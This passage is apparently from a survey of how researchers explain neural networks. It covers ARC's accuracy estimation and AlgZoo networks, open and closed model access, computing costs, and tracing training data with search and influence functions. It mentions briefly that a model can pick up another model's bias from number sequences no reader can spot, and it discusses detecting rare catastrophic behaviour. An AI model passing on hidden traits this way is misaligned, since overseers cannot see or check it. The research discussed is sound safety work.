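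In a 2024 study cited by Wu and colleagues, Yip and colleagues did similar work on modular addition. They worked out how the neurons' cut-offs contribute to a network's answer and used this to bound the network's error quickly.

Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 different proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. They call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". Every approximate explanation of a part of the network leaves a small error with no visible pattern. A proof has to allow for all of these errors pushing the answer in the wrong direction, and this allowance grows as more parts feed into one another. The problem is likely to be much worse in a large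 model, which has far more parts.

### Estimating accuracy without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, asks for an estimate of a network's accuracy instead of a guarantee. Researchers usually estimate accuracy by running the network on random inputs and counting the errors, but what ARC calls a mechanistic estimate has to be deduced from the network's structure.

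ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the network nearly always outputs 1. Someone making a mechanistic estimate may count those hundred outputs, but may not assume anything about other inputs unless the network's structure justifies it.

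ARC's practical interest is in rare disasters. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so nobody could run enough samples to observe the behavior. But someone who knows the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

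One of the two ways ARC judges these estimates is to compare their error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that, with the right explanation of the network, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

The other way is surprise accounting, which ARC uses to decide whether an explanation is complete. Surprise is measured in bits. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 1 in 2¹⁰, so they amount to 10 bits of surprise. The total for an explanation includes the surprise of each fact about the weights that it depends on and that could have been otherwise, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy after the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting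 it, which is roughly how much work it took to find weights that good during training.

An explanation can be complete in the sense that it passes these tests, even if people can't understand it. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network may be as long as the network and just as hard to read, so an algorithm would have to use it.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, provides a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks are recurrent, which means they read the sequence one number at a time and update the same few neurons at each step.

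| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

In a sequence of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network compares two logits, whose difference is a weighted difference of the two inputs. The weights depend on which neurons are active, and this divides the possible inputs into six regions. In four regions, the network is correct as long as one particular weight is larger than the other. The other two regions contain the borderline cases, where the inputs are nearly equal, so the two weights must also be nearly equal there.

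The explanation costs about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which weight is larger in each of the four easy regions.
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the two borderline regions, where the weights agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹.

The small mismatch in the borderline regions implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to what ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to give an equally good estimate. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network, since training probably had to make those weights almost equal, but it did not measure that optimization separately.

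ARC admits that this analysis is close to brute force, since it checks the regions one by one. That works for six regions, but not for a deep network. Each layer, or each step in a recurrent network, can divide the existing regions again, because neurons that are active in one part of a region may be inactive in another. If every layer only doubled the number of regions, 10 layers would produce about a thousand and 60 layers about 10¹⁸. The number of weights grows far more slowly, so with enough layers the explanation would take more bits to write down than the weights, and longer to compute than an estimate from samples.

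The 32-parameter network is already deep enough for this to matter. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, so that one calculation could cover several regions. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, but it is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

ARC looked for features in the 432-parameter network, much as researchers do in large models. Three of the 16 neurons track the largest number so far and how the latest number compares with it. Two more record the largest number with one particular position left out. Using the same idea, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to parts of the hand-built version. ARC also could not account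 for the errors in its approximations, which grow with the complexity of the neurons.

The addition network has about 500 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The addition network had a regular task and more neurons than it needed, whereas the smaller network has only 16 neurons for a less regular task. The smaller network also takes any real numbers as input, so nobody can list all the possibilities. ARC sets a stricter standard, too, because researchers have to predict the accuracy from the explanation as well as show which parts matter.

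ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure, and to do so as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The method has to work on average over versions of the network with random noise added to the weights, so that a lucky guess does not count. For most of its larger networks, ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough.

Several readers posted partial analyses. One found that four neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another reader set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, and accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Ablating almost any part of the network reduced accuracy sharply, so an explanation could leave out very little of it.

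A further analysis described the activations as moving along a spiral, with the angle indicating a position in the sequence. A correction about a quarter as large indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. These are real discoveries about how the network works, but they rest largely on patterns that readers observed by running it, and a mechanistic estimate would require deducing those patterns from the weights. None of these analyses produced the estimate ARC had asked for.

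### A contest on random networks

Later in 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which uses untrained networks. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, entrants receive a network's random weights and a fixed computing budget, and must predict the average activation of its neurons over random inputs. They may use sampling, analysis of the weights, or both.

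The networks in the first round of the competition have 32 layers of 256 neurons, or about 2 million weights. A participant, jamesrahenry, writes in *predicting a network without running* that the prizes total more than $150,000 over two rounds. The organizers score entries only on the final layer. In its *Townhall Summary & Recording*, AIcrowd encourages entrants to use language models.

A network with 2 million random weights may be easier to analyze than a trained network with 432. Random weights follow known statistical laws, so a method can often approximate a layer's activations with a simple distribution and calculate how the next layer changes it. Training creates particular dependencies between weights, and an estimate that misses them can be badly wrong. AIcrowd calls random networks the base case and says that methods for trained networks are "the ultimate goal, and remarkably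 hard".

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the entrants have got. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of entrants' published methods, cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. Entrants competing on score have good reason to keep their methods private until the contest ends, though they must release their code to collect a prize.

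## Getting the weights, the checkpoints and the computing power

Entrants in ARC's contest receive all the weights of the network they have to analyze, but outside researchers studying a company's commercial language model may get only the model's answers.

An outsider's access depends on how the developer released the model. A closed model runs only on servers that the developer or its partners control, so customers send text and get text back. Anyone can download the finished weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and checkpoints from the training run.

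| In late 2026 | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Developers seldom publish sizes | At least 2.8 trillion parameters | 375 billion parameters |
| Reading and changing activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints from pre-training | No | Rarely, and then one or two | Dozens to hundreds |
| Checkpoints from later training stages | No | Usually only the finished model | Usually at least one per stage |
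| Training data | No | Seldom, and not all of it | Yes |

### Closed models

The most capable language models are closed, as Xu, Turki and colleagues note in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Outsiders can't read the models' activations or ablate any part of them, so they can't carry out any step of the analysis that explained the addition network. They can only ask questions and study the answers, along with the probabilities of a few likely next tokens if the interface returns them.

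It can be hard even to know which model produced an answer. A developer can change the model behind an interface at any time, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. Partly for this reason, *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, compares a closed model with an open-weight one. A product may also use more than one model. According to Kimi's model card for K3, when Moonshot AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of very long programming tasks, 35% of the tasks triggered a fallback to another model.

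### Open-weight models

A researcher with a network's final weights can run it on any input, read any activation and ablate any part. This is possible even with the very largest open models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, along with a technical report and three pieces of training software (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

Researchers usually lack copies of a model from earlier in its training. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in October 2026. Three weeks of extra training before the release had raised its scores in coding and cyber defense, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). To find out what that training changed inside the network, a researcher would also need a copy of the weights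 from before it.

A few developers publish a little more. According to akmaier's *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*, Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, both as a finished model and as it stood after pre-training. VentureBeat reported that the American company Arcee did something similar with its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, and also released a copy trained on 10 trillion tokens without any instruction training. Researchers can use such releases to compare a network before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, but two copies are far too few to show when anything developed during pre-training.

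### Fully open models

For years, researchers who needed checkpoints mostly used Pythia, a 2023 family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, but it is now dated. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* points out that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at once.

Ai2, a nonprofit institute, develops the OLMo family. Its Olmo 3 models of November 2025 have 7 and 32 billion parameters and come with full training data, code, checkpoints and logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 added Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 saved most of the 1,707 Olmicro checkpoints every 1,000 training steps, which makes them the closest equivalent in a modern language model to the dense record available for a grokking network.

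The largest fully open model is more than ten times the size of Olmo 3. It has 375 billion parameters and belongs to K2-Horizon, a family of models that the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi launched in September 2026. IFM's parent university, MBZUAI (2026), called the launch the largest fully open release in history. The technical report, *K2-Horizon*, lists 68 checkpoints for the largest model and 380 for the whole family, from every stage of training. Other recent fully open models are much smaller. Apertus 1.5, from Swiss public institutions, has up to 70 billion parameters, and the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has 16 billion. Both releases include checkpoints from the separate stages of post-training.

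Sixty-eight checkpoints are still sparse for a run of this length. The model was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training, so its checkpoints are on average at least 250 billion tokens apart. A change that takes 10 billion tokens could easily begin and end between two checkpoints.

Researchers don't always use the largest model available. *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, a 2026 study of the order in which abilities appear, looked for larger models with frequent checkpoints and used models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

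### How far the fully open models trail

Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and gives its own estimate of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Both figures are for models with downloadable weights, and fully open models are further behind.

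The scores below come from the K3 model card and from IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*. They are probably comparable, even though developers often test models under different conditions, because another model, GLM-5.2, has identical scores on these three tests in both sources' tables.

| | Access | Research physics (CritPt) | Scientific coding (SciCode) | Using software tools (Toolathlon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
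| K2-Horizon 375B | Fully open | 8.6 | 42.7 | 65.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 23.4 | 58.7 | 76.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 28.6 | 60.2 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 32.3 | 56.1 | 74.9 |

K2-Horizon scores fairly close to the two closed models on tool use, but its physics score is less than a third of either's. The closed models' scores date from July 2026, so K2-Horizon is probably further behind the best commercial models of December.

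### What staff inside a laboratory can do

If their employer allows it, staff at a company that develops a closed model can do everything with it that outsiders can do with a fully open one. They can also study models before release, save a checkpoint at any training step, and change the training to see what happens.

A company's own researchers also know how it made the network, which may be hard to tell from the finished weights. For the biggest K2-Horizon model, for example, its developers made five copies of the network, trained each with reinforcement learning for a different kind of work, such as search or scientific reasoning, and then merged the five sets of weights into one. Outsiders know about the merging because the developers described it, but a researcher who had only the merged weights might spend a long time trying to explain a pattern that the merging had caused.

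Even the people who train large models can't repeat a full training run whenever a result looks doubtful. The K2-Horizon team used small experiments to make the main decisions about pre-training before it began, because pre-training uses most of the computing power.

The difference in access also affects how far readers can trust the results. When a company's researchers describe a mechanism in a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat the ablations, so readers have to rely on the company's account or look for the same mechanism in an open model.

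### Sharing a large computer

Many university groups could not run the largest open models even though the weights are free. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, lets them use a shared copy instead. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed NDIF with a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois.

A researcher uses a library called NNsight to write a short program that specifies which text to run, which activations to return and which to change. The library sends these instructions to a server that already has the model in memory, and the server runs them and returns the results. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that separating the experiment from the running model lets many users share the same hardware.

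NDIF issues free access keys. Its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, lists Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, as its largest model. Users can ask the service to load other open models, including checkpoints. NDIF's hardware is modest by commercial standards, with one server of eight H200 GPUs and six servers of four older A40s each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the biggest server has about 1,130 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 needs 810 gigabytes at full precision, and K3 would not fit on that server.

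NDIF can only host models whose weights it has. But Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes the interface as a way to probe a large model without taking possession of its weights. A company could in principle give outsiders the same kind of access to a closed model while keeping the weights on its own servers.

Public money also pays for the open models themselves. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the National Science Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA to build open models for science, with the first computers running since May 2026.

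### Memory for the weights

A 16-bit number takes up two bytes. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters therefore need

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes.

The biggest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion parameters by exact count, so this method predicts that its published files should take up 758 gigabytes, which matches their actual size.

Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding 2 terabytes takes at least 15 of them, which in practice means two servers of eight. Most models of this size use only a small part of the model for each token. In these "mixture-of-experts" models, each layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to just a few. The whole model still has to be in memory because the next token may need different experts.

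Storing the weights less precisely saves memory. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so its 2.8 trillion parameters need about 1.4 terabytes instead of the 5.6 they would need at 16 bits. Resuming training from a checkpoint takes far more memory than running the model, because the optimizer keeps several extra numbers for every parameter. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a trillion parameters.

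### Storage for the activations

Explaining a network also requires its activations on many inputs. In K3, each layer passes on a list of 7,168 numbers for every token. Saving these lists at 16 bits for one layer, over a billion tokens of text, takes

7,168 numbers × 2 bytes × 1,000,000,000 tokens ≈ 14.3 terabytes.

K3 has 93 layers, so saving the activations from all of them would take about 1,330 terabytes. For comparison, the activations of all 512 neurons in the addition network, on every possible input, fit into 26 megabytes.

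A billion tokens is also a small sample, since the largest K2-Horizon model was pre-trained on 15,100 times as many. Researchers can avoid storing the activations by rerunning the model whenever they need them, but each rerun takes more computation.

### Two real bills

Google DeepMind has reported the computing resources used in two large projects that analyzed its open-weight Gemma models. Both projects trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognize.

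| | Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models analyzed | Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Computing power | About 15% of the training of Gemma 2 9B | Not stated |

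The first project produced more than 400 SAEs, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024). Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the second, which covered every layer of the pre-trained and chat versions of every model. Those ten models have about 89 billion parameters in total, and the tools for studying them have at least 11 times as many. Storing 110 petabytes would cost about $2.2 million a month at two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage.

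The cost of storage would not grow in proportion to the size of the model. K3 has about 100 times as many parameters as the largest Gemma 3 model, but it produces only twice as many activations between layers per token, because its layers are a third wider and it has 50% more of them. Most of K3's extra parameters are in its experts, and each mixture-of-experts layer has 896 experts. Activations saved between layers show only the experts' combined output, so a researcher who wants to know how an individual expert works has to record more.

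The SAEs themselves would be expensive. One of the standard sizes in Gemma Scope 2 has about 262,000 features. For K3, a single SAE of that size would need

262,144 features × 7,168 numbers × 2 ≈ 3.8 billion parameters,

where the 2 is there because an SAE has one set of weights for detecting features and another for rebuilding the activations. Gemma Scope 2 covered three places in each layer. Training one such SAE for each of three places in 93 layers would take about a trillion parameters, as many as the whole of Gemma Scope 2, and a larger model may well need a longer list of features.

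It's harder to predict how much computing power such a project would need. If the share stayed at 15%, studying DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Ai2 pre-trained Olmicro 2.7B in about a week on 128 recent GPUs, and the same GPUs would need around four months for this many operations. Companies that train frontier models can afford that, but most universities can't.

This much computing power only produces a list of features. Tracing how features combine into a computation takes more. Google DeepMind's most ambitious tool for this links features across all of a model's layers, and even Google DeepMind trained it only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For larger models, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests using shorter lists of features, because the computing power needed can grow very large.

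### Choosing a model to study

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) advises researchers to start small, start open, and validate. This is sensible for mechanistic work too, because a small open model has some of the advantages of a grokking experiment. For example, pre-training the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one server with eight GPUs, so a university group can repeat the run with different random initial weights or different data.

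The most obvious loss is that the small model may not be able to do the task in question. Google DeepMind extended its tools to 27 billion parameters partly because some behaviors appear only in larger models. Researchers can check this easily by giving the small model the task first. Many abilities do appear in small models. Ai2 found that even its 275-million-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, and that the average scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest one's to within 0.3 points. However, models with similar scores may use different methods, as the clock and pizza networks did.

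Architecture matters as well as size. Pythia uses ordinary attention in every layer. Olmicro replaces it in 80% of its layers with a recurrent mechanism, which carries a running summary forward instead of looking back at each earlier token. K3 uses a closely related mechanism in 69 of its 93 layers. A finding about how information moves between tokens might therefore carry over to K3 more easily from Olmicro than from a Pythia model four times as large.

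The Olmicro models are base models, meaning they have had no post-training. Researchers can use them to study how a network learns grammar or arithmetic, but to study what makes an assistant refuse a request, they need a post-trained model such as Olmo 3, Apertus 1.5 or K2-Horizon.

Open models may also have learned less than closed ones. On a test of factual knowledge in IFM's table, the biggest K2-Horizon model answers 23% of questions correctly, while three closed models answer 40 to 45% correctly. Someone studying how networks store obscure facts would therefore have fewer facts to look for in the open model.

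For many questions, the best choice may be a family of models rather than a single model. Four of the K2-Horizon models, with between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. A researcher can work out a mechanism in the smallest, whose weights take up 10 gigabytes, and look for it in the other three, knowing that different training data can't explain any difference. The 375-billion-parameter model was trained on a different data mix, so a difference there would be harder to interpret.

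None of these models can replace the commercial one to explain why a particular product gave a particular answer. An outsider can use an open model to form a hypothesis about the product, but can test that hypothesis only against the product's answers.

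## Working with training data too large to read

The researchers who explained the addition network knew every pair in its task and which ones it had trained on. They could also remove any pair from the training set and retrain the network to see what difference that pair had made.

Nobody can read all the training data of a large language model. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the data for OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model from Ai2, in *OLMoTrace*. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 26,000 years to finish. Researchers therefore have to use programs that search the data or estimate its effects, and these programs make mistakes that are hard to detect.

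### What the model has already seen

Even in the addition table, the test pairs are not fully separate from the training pairs. The pairs 30 + 70 and 70 + 30 have the same answer, and about 30% of the test pairs appear in reverse order in the training set. But a researcher can list those pairs and measure accuracy on them separately.

Copies on the web are much harder to track. Liu and colleagues note that many documents occur more than ten times in OLMo's pre-training data, and a search for exact copies will miss translations and reworded versions. Test questions are a particular problem because once an exam is public, its questions and solutions can end up in the next model's training data, and that model's score may then reflect memory as much as skill.

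Researchers who can search the training data can sort test items by whether their phrases occur in it, but a match can be hard to interpret. OLMo 2 solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and one line of its solution, which calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, appears word for word in its post-training data. Many problems need that same line, so the match doesn't show that the question had leaked.

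The data also comes from very different sources. Post-training data makes up only 1.6 billion of OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens, or about one in 2,900, so a random sample of the whole corpus would contain almost none of it.

For most commercial models, outsiders can't start on these problems because the developers have not published the training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Gemma*, last updated in January 2026, lists no details of the pre-training or instruction-tuning data for Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, even though the model's weights are public. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but researchers can't use a summary to search the data for a particular sentence.

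### Removing one example

A language model is trained on most of its text only about once, so a passage may appear in the training data without leaving a measurable trace in the model.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tested this by changing one piece of training text and repeating the whole run. They trained 32 copies of a small GPT-2 language model (124 million parameters) on 2.5 billion tokens. Early in 24 of the runs, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single training step with a row containing a 194-token passage. The passage was ordinary prose in some runs and random characters in others. Runs with the same random starting values were bit-for-bit identical until that step.

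Fifty steps later, the models that had seen one of the two prose passages gave its tokens about 4% more probability than the models that had seen the other passage instead. This held for all eight sets of starting values. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference. The effect had clearly shrunk for one passage, but the final measurement for the other was too noisy to detect even an effect as large as the original.

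The change also moved the final weights by up to 44% of the distance between models with different random starting values, yet the models behaved almost identically. Someone who compared only the weights would greatly overestimate that one row's importance. The experiment covers only a passage that appeared once, early in training. A passage that appeared near the end or in many copies would probably have a larger effect.

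Removing everything about a subject is difficult too. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that supported certain facts. For a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both places, and sentences that mentioned only one if its name was not too common. Accuracy on such facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% in another. The models may have guessed some answers from general patterns, and the filter may have missed some sentences. Removing data also corrected a few answers. For example, a model trained without the sentences about Warsaw could pick Prague as the Czech capital when it had previously been wrong.

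Such side effects can matter in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made the model memorize more of the personal information that remained. It also describes models that picked up another model's bias by training on number sequences it had produced. A person could read every sequence without finding the bias.

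### Searching for exact matches

Searching the data is the most direct substitute for reading it. OLMoTrace finds the phrases in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, usually within seconds.

It can do this because Ai2 sorted the data in advance, treating the text from each position onward as a separate entry and putting the entries in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the entries are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Every phrase in the data is the beginning of some entry, and all the entries that begin with the same phrase are next to each other. To look up a phrase, the program checks the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain the phrase, and repeats with the other half. About 40 rounds are enough for trillions of entries.

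For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest phrase starting there that occurs in the training data. It drops phrases that are contained in longer ones and keeps those that are long or contain unusual words. It then shows up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query.

The search took 4.46 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens, on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of solid-state storage and no GPU. The largest model in the original system has 32 billion parameters, but the search never runs the model, so the resources it needs depend on the amount of data and the length of the answer. A company could run the same search for a trillion-parameter model if it holds the training data.

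The results show only where a phrase occurs in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the model's answer, or even as supporting evidence for it. They had another language model judge the results, and it rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

Exact search also misses anything the model has rephrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with some variables renamed. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a standard ranking measure. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on the 32-billion-parameter model's answers to moral questions and found little copied text in any language. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decision, although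 the decision is probably also the shortest part.

### Influence functions

Influence functions can link a model's answer to training text that shares no words with it. They estimate, without retraining the model, how its weights would shift if one training example had counted slightly more.

The calculation starts from the gradient of the loss on each example z, written ∇L(z). It contains one number per weight, the rate at which the loss on that example rises as the weight increases. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, the average gradient over all the training examples is zero, because otherwise a small change to the weights would reduce the loss further.

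Giving the example z a little extra importance, ε, adds ε∇L(z) to this average, so the weights have to shift until the total is zero again. How far they shift depends on the Hessian, H, a square table of numbers that describes how the average gradient changes when the weights change. A shift of Δ changes the average gradient by about HΔ, so the new balance is

HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).

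H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Multiplying by the gradient for a particular answer converts the shift in the weights into a change in the loss on that answer:

influence of z on the answer = −∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A negative number means that the example made the answer more likely.

For example, suppose a model with a single weight learns the average of the numbers 2, 4 and 9, using half the squared error as its loss. The weight settles at 5, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. Removing one of three examples corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will shift the weight by −4/3, to about 3.67. The true average of 2 and 4 is 3, so the estimate is poor, because removing one example in three is a large change. With a thousand numbers, the predicted shift would be within 0.1% of the true one.

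The Hessian causes more serious problems in large networks. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. It may also have no inverse, because some changes to the weights do not affect the loss, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum.

Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with a similar matrix that always has an inverse, which slightly changes what they are estimating. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that the resulting scores describe how the trained model responds when an example is given more weight. They do not directly predict the result of retraining without that example.

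A method called K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of the matrix by combining two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it stores about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion.

The gradients are also too large to store. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) report in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one example's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. They compress each gradient to less than 16 kilobytes, mostly by keeping only the signs of a limited number of combined values.

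### How far the estimates can be trusted

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first to apply the method to language models with around a billion parameters or more. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) then covered a whole pre-training corpus, though a small one by current standards. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) studied the largest model among these papers, but covered only its fine-tuning data, the curated examples used after pre-training.

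| | Largest model | Data searched | How the team checked scores for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | A small part of the pre-training data | Comparison with a more exact solution of the modified problem |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | All 160 billion tokens of pre-training data | One extra training step on the examples found |
| Li and colleagues | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | One extra training step on the examples found |
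| Heo and colleagues | 32 billion | Fine-tuning data | Comparison with uncompressed influence scores |

None of these checks involves retraining a large model without the example, which would cost too much. Li and colleagues did this with a small GPT-2 model and 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 examples one at a time, repeated each run with 50 random starting points, and compared the measured effects with their estimates. The rank correlation was about 0.40, where 1 would mean the estimates put the examples in the same order as the measured effects and 0 would mean they did no better than chance.

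For a model with 70 billion parameters, the most accurate setting needed about 1.4 terabytes of storage and took 14 minutes for 1,000 answers, after the program had computed a gradient for every training example. Computing those gradients takes the most computation, and for pre-training data it would have to cover trillions of tokens.

A passage can also have a high influence score without containing the relevant information. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, which doesn't use the model, was better than their own method at finding passages that state a fact. Their method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the right answer when it trained on them again. Many of those passages only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as the models grew and trained on more data.

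Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores more directly. They had trained models with and without certain sentences, so they knew which sentences a model needed for particular points of grammar, and they checked whether these were among the ten with the highest scores. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten were sentences of the right kind. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself". BM25, which only matches words, reached 100% for reflexives.

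Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". But for facts in the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top sentences mentioned both names involved, and 66% mentioned just one.

The scores can suggest what kind of text a model learned from, but they are weak evidence about any single document. Grosse and colleagues analyzed models smaller than the assistant whose answers they were studying. Because influence patterns changed with size, they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant.

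### Using many runs, or the whole training history

Retraining can give better estimates when the model is small enough. In a method called datamodels, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear formula that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in its subset. Chang and colleagues rule this out for pre-training, which is expensive even once.

TracIn, a method from 2020, uses saved checkpoints instead. A training step on example z changes the loss on a test answer by about

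−η ∇L(answer) · ∇L(z),

where η is the size of the step. TracIn adds up such products over the available checkpoints and needs no inverse Hessian. But it assumes that the gradients at a checkpoint are typical of the training around it, which is doubtful when checkpoints are as far apart as those of the largest K2-Horizon model. Sindlinger and colleagues tested a simpler version that compares gradients only at the end of training, and it was consistently the weakest of their three methods.

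A newer approach works backward through every training step to calculate exactly how the final output depends on the weight given to each training example. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses this approach to compute influence without approximating the Hessian. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the results predict the effect of removing training data almost perfectly.

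The predictions apply to one training run, with its random starting values and order of data held fixed. They also depend on how smoothly the output responds to small changes in the data, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that their validity varies with the training recipe. For large models, the computation required is a bigger obstacle. If the original run took T steps, *MAGIC* needs T + T log T steps for each output it explains, so explaining one output of a commercial model would take more computation than training the model did.

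### Choosing the inputs to study

Researchers also need data to run through the finished model. Any explanation of a large language model is based on a sample of inputs, and the choice of sample can change the explanation.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly this can go wrong. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at the ten that activated a given neuron most strongly.

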